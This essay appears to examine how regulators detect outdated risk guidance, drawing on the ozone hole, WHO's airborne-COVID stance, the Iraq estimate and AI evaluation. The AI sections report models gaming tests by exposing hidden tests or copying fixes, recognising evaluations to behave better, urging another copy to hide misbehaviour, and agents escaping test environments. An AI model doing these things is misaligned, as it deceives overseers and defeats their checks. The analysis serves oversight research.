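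Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted a similar safe harbour for AI. Developers, evaluators and government bodies may keep quiet about a danger if disclosing it before a remedy exists could bring a lawsuit or damage their reputation. The aviation model would need changes. Leaving the name off a report protects a pilot because thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so readers could often guess which one had written an anonymous report. Jackson and colleagues suggest tiered disclosure, in which trusted technical bodies see the details and everyone else gets the general lesson.

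Reports also need enough detail to be useful, as the Davis-Besse case showed. Existing AI incident data often record that something happened but not which tools or abilities the AI system used. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't mention AI's part in an attack, even when other sources confirm it. Workshop participants worried that developers publicise their successes more readily than their failures. An account of a near miss should at least state what the system could access, which safeguards failed, which ones worked, and how people noticed the problem.

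Legal duties to report AI incidents still mostly cover harm that has already happened. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and it defines these by their outcomes, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, as the legislature passed it in 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. Three of the four kinds it lists involve death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe.

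The remaining kind is closer to a near miss. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. An agent that escaped a test and broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer would apparently not qualify. Nuclear regulators would have learned very little in the 1970s if plants had reported only the failures that injured people.

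### More reports without more danger

A rise in reports may only mean that people have become better at reporting. That could explain part of the recent increase in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported, because investigators who have learned to look for AI will find more of it.

The number of reports can be a misleading measure of safety, as it was for nuclear reactors. The precursor programme had about 1,800 event reports a year for 1969 to 1979 and 4,100 a year for 1980 and 1981. More reactors were running by then, and the reporting rules had changed. Over the same period, the estimated rate of severe core damage fell.

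An institution can estimate how much of a rise comes from better reporting if it has two separate sources. Suppose that companies report n₁ incidents, outside investigators find n₂, and m appear on both lists. If the lists are independent, the companies' share of all incidents should be about the same as their share of those the investigators found, so the total is roughly:

total incidents = n₁ × n₂ / m

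If companies report 20 incidents one year, investigators find 15, and five are on both lists, the estimated total is 60. The next year the companies report 40, the investigators find 30, and 20 are on both lists. Reports have doubled, but the estimated total is still 60. In practice the lists are rarely independent, because a spectacular incident is likely to be on both. The estimate is then too low, so it works better for comparing two years than for counting the incidents in either.

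The precursor analysts reread a tenth of their 19,400 reports and found four precursors they had missed. From this, they estimated that they had caught about 83% of the total. An AI incident centre could repeat such a check every year and publish the result beside its count.

Underreporting is a much weaker objection when a single event contradicts an assumption. If guidance assumes that agents cannot escape a test environment, one well-documented escape is enough to justify reviewing the guidance, however many others went unreported.

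## Tests and measurements that stop registering change

In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone layer above their station at Halley Bay was thinning sharply every spring. EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* puts the loss at almost 50% in ten years. Scientists had suspected that chlorofluorocarbons, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, destroyed ozone, but they expected a global loss of only about 1% per decade. NASA had measured global ozone by satellite since 1978 and had published nothing that contradicted this forecast. Anyone who checked the expert view against the satellite record in 1984 would have concluded that the experts were still right.

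### What NASA knew about the ozone hole

The popular explanation is that NASA missed the low ozone values because a computer discarded them. According to *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, NASA's scientists told the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range and found the low values only when they went back to the data after Farman's paper.

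Bhartia and McPeters (2018), both NASA scientists, give a different account in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Bhartia worked on the data at the time. The satellite measured ultraviolet light coming back from the atmosphere, and software calculated the amount of ozone by comparing the measurements with 21 standard profiles. These covered 200 to 650 Dobson units (100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick). The software could not reliably convert readings far outside that range, so it kept them but flagged them as suspect. *What did NASA know?* (Gavin, 2017) gives the cut-off as 180 units.

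Processing ran about nine months behind, so the team did not get to the data for October 1983 until June 1984 (August, in Gavin's account). Bhartia and McPeters write that staff noticed the surge of flagged readings within hours. They soon ruled out a fault in the satellite and looked for a ground measurement to compare with its readings. They had data from only one Antarctic station, at the South Pole, which showed a normal value of about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's. The South Pole figure was wrong because somebody had read the wrong channels on the instrument, but the station's scientists did not withdraw it until 1986. Correct South Pole data from October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary to a conference the following August, and Farman's paper came out in between.

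The correct ground data had existed all along. Jonathan Shanklin, one of Farman's co-authors, wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm values of about 200 units at Halley Bay. His letter went to a centre that measured ozone with balloons and rockets but did not run the satellite instruments.

Farman's account is less favorable to NASA. In an interview quoted in a reader comment on Gavin's article, he said that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking at it. The NASA scientists have reputations to defend, but the conference summary shows that they knew of the loss before Farman published, though not how quickly they noticed it.

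On either account, the share of readings that the software flagged was the best warning available. When a system suddenly rejects far more data than usual, either the instrument has broken or what it measures has changed, and somebody should find out which. If the published average leaves out the rejected readings, people who see only the average can't tell that anything unusual has happened.

### New information that makes beliefs worse

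The bad South Pole reading did more harm than no reading would have. Climate researchers use the term negative learning for cases where new information moves expert belief away from the truth. Their likely examples include ozone depletion, the stability of the West Antarctic ice sheet, and projections of population and energy use.

Negative learning can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. Suppose a team thinks a satellite's low ozone reading is equally likely to reflect a real loss or a fault, and trusts the ground station to be right 95% of the time. When the station reports a normal value, the team's belief in a real loss falls from 50% to 5%. If the same misread instrument gives a second normal value and the team treats it as independent, that belief falls to 0.3%. The team has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its assumption about the station is false, so each further normal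 reading makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

Evidence surveillance does not protect against this problem, because it would only pick up the new reading and pass it on. Frequent revisions by experts are not enough reassurance either. An institution that relies on those experts also has to check whether the measurements behind the revisions can still register the change that matters. Tests of AI models can lose that ability in several ways.

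### A test with too few hard tasks

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time a human expert needs for it. The time horizon is the expert time at which that chance is 50%. This method works when the model fails many of the longer tasks. If the model solves nearly all the tasks, the 50% point lies beyond the longest of them, and the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve past the data.

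METR acknowledged in January 2026 that its test suite contained relatively few tasks the latest models could not do. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. On 8 May, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

A test can hide a large improvement when scores are near its ceiling. Suppose a test has ten hard tasks. A model that fails one such task in ten will get all ten right 35% of the time, while a model that fails one in 100 will do so 90% of the time. The second model makes a tenth as many errors, yet the two will often have the same score. The ceiling makes the newest models look less capable than they are and progress look slower, so risk estimates based on the test will tend to be too low. An institution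 that watched only the score might conclude that last year's guidance still held.

A headroom check, which estimates how soon models will reach a test's limit, can predict this. Opus 4.5's horizon was a third of the 16-hour limit. At METR's fastest doubling time, 89 days, models would reach the limit in 141 days. METR first published an estimate for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, and 141 days later is 9 May 2026, a day after the notice appeared. The match is partly luck, and METR had not stated the limit in December. Still, the calculation takes a minute and would have shown anyone relying on the chart that a harder test had to be ready by spring.

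Harder tests take longer to build than that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update that appeared in November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks can measure models much more capable than current ones, but people have to mark them, so testers can run fewer. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before its release, it tested the model's capabilities with five tasks over ten working days.

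A low top score doesn't guarantee that a test can register further progress either. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) presents a benchmark covering fields from chip design to law, on which the best model scores 12%. Models can gain the other 88 points only if every task can be done and the marking is right.

### Faulty marking and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, for a long time the standard test of AI coding, has 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model receives a bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes automatic tests it can't see. Three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A reader could have taken this as a sign that AI coding was levelling off.

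To find out whether the models or the problems were at fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that required an unstated detail, such as a particular function name, and so rejected fixes that worked. Other tests checked for features that the bug report had not requested.

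About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score at most 84%, so the leading models, at 80.9%, were much closer to the top than they appeared. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had estimated an error rate of 5–10%, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning showed it using release notes for a later version of the software to work out what the hidden tests would require. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem. All three could recite fixes or exact details for some problems, so they had evidently seen them in training. For one problem, Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only the problem's identification number.

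A risk assessment based on SWE-bench Verified could have been too low, because faulty marking makes a model look less capable than it is, or too high, because leaked answers make it look more capable. No one could tell which from the score alone. Auditing the failed items reveals the faulty marking, but finding undeserved passes requires a separate check, such as asking the model to recite the answers or rerunning the test where it can't access them.

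In the same announcement, OpenAI recommended that developers move to SWE-Bench Pro, which it later had to audit as well. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In separate reviews of these tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken ones and a panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, about ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. Some of those tasks favoured the model because their tests accepted incomplete fixes.

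Others had noticed problems with SWE-Bench Pro. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong discussion, someone who had audited the whole set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable and said that its maintainers had not replied to a report. This estimate is lower than OpenAI's, perhaps because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

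The software company Cursor tested how much this copying raised scores. Hyrax (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it solved. When Cursor cut off the project histories and most of the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The tasks with looked-up fixes had contributed about 55 points to the original score, but the score fell by only 14, so an official who knew only the 63% figure would have discounted the score too much. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix, unless it remembered the answers from training.

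### One model with three results

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had run with the same setup. For example, the model smuggled code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
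|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, which would be more than a year of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. Under the usual rule, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Under the most generous rule, it was far ahead of both.

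Counting every cheat as a failure tends to understate a model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without it, but counting cheats as successes overstates its skill at the intended task. Which error matters more depends on the danger being assessed. Somebody who wants to know whether AI can replace software engineers should give no credit for cheating. If the concern is agents breaking out of their test environment, as OpenAI's did in July, a model that finds and exploits a flaw in the test has shown the relevant ability.

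METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That is a sensible fallback, but not quite a second independent measurement, because OpenAI developed Sol and a trend can't reveal a model that departs from it.

The software used to run a model can affect its score as much as the scoring method does. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, with its developer's own setup but 62.7% with the neutral one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Epoch AI saw scores on SWE-bench Verified rise significantly in February 2026 after it improved its testing software and raised the limits on how much text a model could process. Someone comparing January's chart with March's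 could have mistaken the effect of these changes for progress in the models. Testers can guard against this by rerunning an old model under the new conditions and by setting the scoring rule before they see any results.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. OpenAI had also shared incidents from its own use of the model, including attempts to get another copy to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

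If a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, but recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers will measure a rate of 2.5%. If its successor misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate will fall to 2% even though the real rate has doubled. These numbers are invented, but tests will always understate the real rate if models behave better when they recognise a test. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by recognising a test and failing it on purpose.

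This is why METR found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring. It suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked, and METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If tests were the only evidence, it would be fair to object that no result could be reassuring, since both good and bad behaviour now count as grounds for concern. Records of real use can show whether a model has improved or has learned to avoid detection. If the second model above misbehaves five times as often at work as in tests, its good test results came from recognising the tests. If the two rates match, the improvement is more likely to be real.

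The comparison has weaknesses. Real tasks differ from test tasks, so testers would need to replay some real ones as tests before attributing the gap to the model recognizing tests. A model may also notice that someone is monitoring its work. Only the developer holds the records. METR pointed out that the usual evaluation before release cannot settle whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because answering that question requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

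### Whether several flawed tests are enough

A natural reply is that no single test has to be perfect, because an institution can look at many and let their errors cancel out. Suppose each of n tests has a typical error of σ, and the errors of any two tests have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is then

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

With ten tests and independent errors (ρ = 0), the average is off by 0.32σ, which supports the reply. If ρ is 0.5, the average is off by 0.74σ, and even a thousand tests would not bring that below 0.7σ. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that shifts every test equally.

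AI tests share many errors. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro both took their problems from the histories of software projects, and OpenAI found the same kinds of fault in both. Most benchmarks also consist of tasks that a computer can mark. In its guide to time horizons, METR describes these tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and adds that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. Naam argues that automatic marking selects for clear-cut problems. Ten such benchmarks could give similar results and all overstate what AI can do in an office. And if a model recognises tests in general, its behaviour will mislead every tester.

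Tests of released models also all miss the more capable models that companies use internally. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that public models alone can suggest steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos, but that the acceleration is plain once internal models are included. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That assessment differs in kind from a benchmark, but METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

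If every human completion time in METR's data were twice what it should be, every horizon would be too, but the growth rate would stay the same. This is largely why ErnestScribbler found the doubling time so much steadier than the horizons. An error that grows with task difficulty, however, would distort the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

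Before relying on the agreement between two measures, an institution should therefore ask what single fault could make both wrong. It is hard to think of one that would affect both a benchmark and a survey of how staff use AI, so their agreement is informative even if both are crude. Disagreement is also useful, though the institution needs a third measure to tell which of the two is wrong. In 1984, readings from NASA's satellite and the South Pole station disagreed for months, while the Halley Bay readings that could have shown which was wrong were in Britain.

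## Independent reviewers and internal dissent

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as a "FACT" on Twitter that COVID-19 was not airborne, and it called claims to the contrary misinformation. WHO believed the virus travelled in droplets that soon fell to the ground, so it advised people to wash their hands, clean surfaces and keep their distance. It made an exception for certain hospital procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe, which could spray finer particles into the air.

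Four days later, 36 experts, including physicists, doctors and engineers, petitioned WHO to change its advice. Morawska, Bahnfleth and colleagues report in *Coronavirus Disease 2019 and Airborne Transmission* that a WHO official phoned within an hour and a tense conference call followed, but the written reply of 16 April kept to the old position. Two journals turned down a longer version of the petition before Morawska and Milton (2020) published it on 6 July as an open letter, *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)*, with the support of 239 scientists.

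WHO officials acknowledged the next day that evidence of airborne spread was emerging, although *Communicating scientific uncertainty in a rapidly evolving situation*, a study of Canadian news coverage, records them as answering that the evidence was unconvincing. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) describes the later steps. On 30 April 2021, nearly 13 months after the petition, WHO accepted that small airborne particles were important but avoided the word "airborne". It used the word plainly in December 2021, on one page of its website. Several of Jimenez's co-authors had signed the petition, so both of the fullest accounts come from people whose view prevailed.

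On 18 April 2024, four years after the petition, WHO (2024) announced new agreed terms. The report behind them, *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024), describes infection "through the air" as either inhalation at any distance or the direct landing of particles on the mouth, nose or eyes. It left WHO's infection-control guidance, including its advice to hospitals, unchanged pending further research.

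### Five microns or a hundred

In July 2020 WHO still set the boundary between falling droplets and airborne particles at a diameter of 5 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Jimenez and colleagues put the true boundary at 60–100 microns. A 100-micron particle is 20 times as wide as a 5-micron one and 8,000 times as heavy.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. A small droplet of diameter d and density ρ soon falls at a steady speed, because the drag of the air balances its weight. If the air has viscosity μ and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the time it takes to fall from a height h is

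t = 18μh / (ρgd²)

| Diameter of a water droplet | Time to fall 1.5 metres in still air |
|---|---|
| 5 microns | 33 minutes |
| 30 microns | about 1 minute |
| 100 microns | about 5 seconds |

Real droplets also evaporate, which keeps them airborne longer, and air currents carry them. Morawska and Milton calculate that a 5-micron droplet would drift tens of metres indoors before it landed.

In 1934 the engineer William Wells published the correct size boundary between droplets that fall and those that stay in the air. Jimenez and colleagues trace the incorrect 5-micron boundary to tuberculosis, which infects people only if the bacteria reach the deepest part of the lungs. Particles have to be smaller than about 5 microns to get that far. In the 1960s tuberculosis was the only disease doctors accepted as airborne, and somebody apparently confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the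 size that stays in the air. Other authors then copied the figure for half a century.

Aerosol physicists noticed the error because their work involves measuring how particles move. Infection-control specialists had inherited their reasoning from Charles Chapin, an American health officer who argued in 1910 that people mostly catch diseases from those close to them, and that droplets must therefore be responsible. But fine particles are also most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so infection at close range is hardly evidence for droplets over airborne spread. Researchers made the same inference for decades. When illness fell after a study reduced crowding in military barracks, they took this as support for droplets. Many infection-control specialists also worked in modern hospitals with good ventilation, where airborne spread would have been harder to see.

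WHO's statement was therefore wrong when it was issued. Nobody in March 2020 had enough evidence to state as fact that the virus was not airborne, and the 5-micron figure had always been wrong. The guidance would have been sound if WHO had said that close contact was the main known danger and that it could not rule out airborne spread.

### Why WHO was cautious

WHO had respectable motives for its caution. Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, point out that protective equipment was scarce when WHO posted its message. If WHO had called the virus airborne, hospitals would have needed respirators and isolation rooms that many could not get. WHO's advisers were mostly hospital clinicians, who trust randomised trials more than reasoning from physics, and many plausible mechanisms in medicine have failed in trials. *Miasmas,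 mental models and preventive public health* sides with the challengers but describes their opponents as mostly sincere and warns against dismissing them as cranks.

Morawska and Milton admitted that the evidence for airborne spread was also incomplete. A reviewer who recommended rejecting their letter objected that cases were falling in many countries that had taken no measures against airborne spread. That was true, though lockdowns could explain the decline.

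A shortage of respirators is a good reason to reserve them for the staff at greatest risk, but it doesn't justify telling everyone else that the danger doesn't exist. Opening a window takes little effort, even when respirators are scarce. Japan, one of the cases Greenhalgh and colleagues studied, accepted airborne spread early and acted on it, which shows that governments did not have to wait for WHO.

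### How a non-expert can judge between experts

Suppose a health minister read both the petition and WHO's reply in April 2020. She couldn't measure the virus in the air herself, and each side had professors who said the other was wrong. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman named five sources of evidence that a non-expert can use in such a case: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what third parties think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

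A minister can't check most of the premises in a technical argument, but Goldman suggests that she can observe how each side handles the other's objections. The petitioners sent WHO a document that answered the points from the conference call. The part of WHO's reply that Morawska and colleagues quote restated WHO's view and said that many independent experts supported it. Morawska and Milton also argued that the evidence for spread by droplets and surfaces was just as incomplete, which a minister could follow without knowing any physics. She could have asked WHO for its best evidence on droplets. According to Jimenez and colleagues, a review published around then had found no direct evidence that large droplets transmit any disease. Skill in debate is still a weak guide, because a confident crank can argue better than a careful scientist.

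More experts sided with WHO than with its critics, but Goldman warns that extra believers add little unless they formed their opinions independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to hold a view if it is true as if it is false. Ten experts who reached it separately multiply the odds that it is true by 1,024. If nine of them are repeating what the tenth taught them, the odds only double. Most infection-control specialists had learned the droplet theory from the same tradition. The letter's 239 supporters were not an independent sample either, because the organisers approached people they expected to be sympathetic and gave them a finished text to sign. Their range of fields, from virology to building engineering, was more informative than their number.

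Third-party opinions were mixed. Journals had rejected the challengers' work, which ought to lower a minister's confidence in them, but Lidia Morawska, who organised the petition, ran a laboratory that was a WHO collaborating centre. Credentials are more useful if the minister splits the question, because physicists are better placed to judge how long a droplet stays in the air, while doctors know more about which precautions a busy ward can keep up.

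Both sides had interests. WHO had to consider costs and supplies, and after its March message it also had its reputation to protect. Jimenez and colleagues quote an adviser to one government who privately asked for an approach that would let officials "save face". Some of the challengers came from professional bodies for heating and ventilation, whose members would gain work if governments invested in cleaner air. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't show who was right.

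Goldman puts most hope in track records, because a claim that only experts can assess today may have an outcome that anybody can see later. The droplet school had a poor record on this question. Doctors classed tuberculosis as a droplet disease until a 1962 experiment in which guinea pigs caught it from the air of a hospital ward. Until the 1980s, they resisted the idea that measles and chickenpox were airborne. But Jimenez and colleagues chose these examples with hindsight, and earlier generations had made the opposite mistake of blaming bad air for cholera and malaria. The aerosol scientists had hardly any record of predicting epidemics.

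For the minister, the arguments and the track record gave the challengers some support, while the other three sources were divided. That would have been enough to justify asking for an independent review within weeks and recommending open windows in the meantime, though it would not have shown that the virus was airborne.

### Most challengers are wrong

In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa invited scientists who denied that HIV causes AIDS to sit on an advisory panel alongside mainstream researchers. The best-known of them, Peter Duesberg, was a molecular biologist and a member of the US National Academy of Sciences. The panel could not agree, and the government delayed giving patients antiretroviral drugs. Chigwedere and colleagues, in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (2008), estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths.

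Mbeki could have defended the panel much as an admirer would defend the airborne petition, by saying that the dissenters had credentials and the establishment had been wrong before. But a 1995 British study had already tested Duesberg's theory that drug use and AIDS treatments caused AIDS, and he did not change his mind in response. The study followed people with haemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products. Among those with severe haemophilia, the death rate rose about tenfold in the infected and stayed flat in the uninfected, although both groups received similar treatment for haemophilia.

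The airborne petition differed in ways that a non-expert could have noticed. Its published version made physical claims that an independent physicist could check, such as how far a 5-micron droplet drifts before it lands. The petitioners had skills that WHO's advisers mostly lacked. They could also explain the other side's evidence, since keeping one's distance reduces infection under either theory. Most importantly, nobody had yet done a fair test. The review of airborne spread that WHO later commissioned counted only the recovery of live virus from the air as evidence, and according to Jimenez and colleagues, no laboratory had managed the equivalent even for tuberculosis or measles.

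A rough screen of this sort is useful even if correct dissents are rare. Suppose that 2 in 100 challenges are correct, and that the screen passes 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the others. About 11 of the 100 will pass, and about 14% of those will be correct. That rate is far too low to justify changing the guidance, but high enough to justify a few weeks of a reviewer's time when the stakes are large. These numbers are invented, but an institution that kept a file of past challenges could start to replace them with real ones.

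### The recorded dissent on Iraqi weapons

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and gave its reasons in the document itself. It did not think the evidence made a compelling case, and it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Specialists at the Department of Energy, who knew more about enriching uranium than anyone else in the government, thought the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were probably not for that purpose. They were in the minority, as the people with the most relevant technical skill were with COVID-19.

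Within two weeks Congress voted to authorise a war. The public version of the estimate mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but it did not identify those specialists and left out the bureau's wider doubts. In January 2003 President Bush repeated the uranium claim in his State of the Union address. A White House official later told reporters that neither the president nor his national security adviser had read the whole estimate. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme since 1991.

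The dissenters were not right about everything, since the bureau accepted the view that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A better footnote probably would not have prevented the war, because the administration had other reasons for it. The procedure for recording disagreement worked as its designers intended but made no visible difference to the decision. Officials and members of Congress with access to the full, classified estimate could read the dissent, but nobody had to answer it. The nuclear regulators went further after the Lewis review of reactor risk and told their staff to find the decisions that had relied on the discredited estimate. A government could similarly require the official who overrules a dissent to give written reasons before acting.

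### Alerts and audits for AI

The EU's AI Act gives some dissenters a formal position that the 36 petitioners lacked. A scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the European Commission's AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that an undesignated model meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then demand documents, have the model evaluated, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it.

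Like the readers of the Iraq estimate, the Commission may act on a warning but doesn't have to. The panel also needs information to support a suspicion, and has to go through the Commission to get it from a developer. The Commission also chooses the panel's members. If they all came from the same field as its other advisers, experts from other fields would still have to petition from outside, as the aerosol physicists did.

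In the United States, the states have acted before the federal government. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which rely on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois law adds outside audits. The report defends mandatory transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

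How well an audit can detect outdated guidance depends on what the auditor is told to check. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety framework will pass a company that follows an outdated one. To catch the problem, the auditor must also check whether the framework's tests still detect change and whether its assumptions still hold. The auditor also has a reason to be lenient if the company pays for the audit, picks the auditor and can replace it the next year.

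### Access that depends on the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. He proposed, among other things, that third-party evaluators verify whether developers keep their safety commitments, Mondaq reports. Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

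It is too early to say much about the results. The clearest public example of outside access since then is METR's October assessment of Anthropic, discussed above, which the company redacted heavily before publication. A company may have good commercial or security reasons to redact, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see. A ministry is then in the same position as the minister with the petition. An agreement could help by letting the evaluator say publicly how much the company removed and whether the removals affect the conclusion.

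Developers can also decline to give outside reviewers voluntary access. Mondaq reports that Anthropic chose not to submit one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to the UK AI Security Institute before release, and calls this a first for a major model. It gives no reason for the decision, and a single legal commentary is thin evidence, so the claim needs confirmation from Anthropic or the institute. If the claim is right, it shows a weakness in relying on the institute's results, though not that the model was dangerous. When developers choose which models to submit, the models that nobody outside has tested may differ in risk from the rest.

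In the same month, a UK parliamentary committee recommended giving the institute a basis in law. OpenAI has also suggested giving it a central role in any new British regime. If the law required developers to submit models, they could no longer decline, but the institute would need enough staff to test every model it received.

### Employees who speak up

Employees often know before any outsider that a safety assessment no longer fits the company's newest model. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

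California's SB 53 forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the general whistleblower law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

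Neither law fits outdated guidance very well. Suppose an engineer believes that her company's test for biological risk stopped being informative in the spring. Nobody has broken a rule, and she can't point to an imminent disaster. Hers is a technical disagreement, like the State Department's over uranium, and it belongs in the company's own risk assessment more than in a legal proceeding. A company could let staff attach a signed or anonymous dissent to each assessment and send both to the regulator.

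### Advisers, auditors and a consensus body

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants thought that the same organisation should not help a developer build its risk model and later audit it. An auditor that helped build the model would be checking its own work, and might lose a client by finding fault. The participants preferred that developers produce the basic risk model and outside evaluators test, challenge or extend it with their own information. Jackson and colleagues suggest assigning evaluators at random from a pool, so that no developer can choose a friendly one.

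WHO's handling of airborne spread supports the case for separation. WHO had publicly denied airborne spread, yet it also chose who would review the evidence and included no aerosol scientist. Separation is harder in AI because few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer or want to. A strict rule could leave independent auditors who don't know what to look for. Requiring a gap of a few years between advising a company and auditing it might keep more of the expertise.

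Companies can also separate some of these roles internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. This helps prevent people from evaluating their own work, but everyone involved still has the same employer.

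Workshop participants saw the appeal of a single international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines many independently built models into one assessment. They also noted that because the IPCC works by consensus, governments that prefer low estimates can put pressure on it. Jackson and colleagues write that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. This is limited evidence of understatement, since a good central estimate should usually fall below the upper range. The concern about pressure does not depend on this comparison, and it applies to AI because AI companies and the governments that host them have strong reasons to want their systems to look safe.

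Defenders of consensus reply that it gives an assessment legitimacy. A minister can dismiss a report by outside experts, however able, more easily than one her own government helped to write. Jackson and colleagues attribute legitimacy to broad participation, which is slightly different because a body can hear everyone without requiring them to agree. They accept that a small specialist group may work better but struggle to win trust or get access to information.

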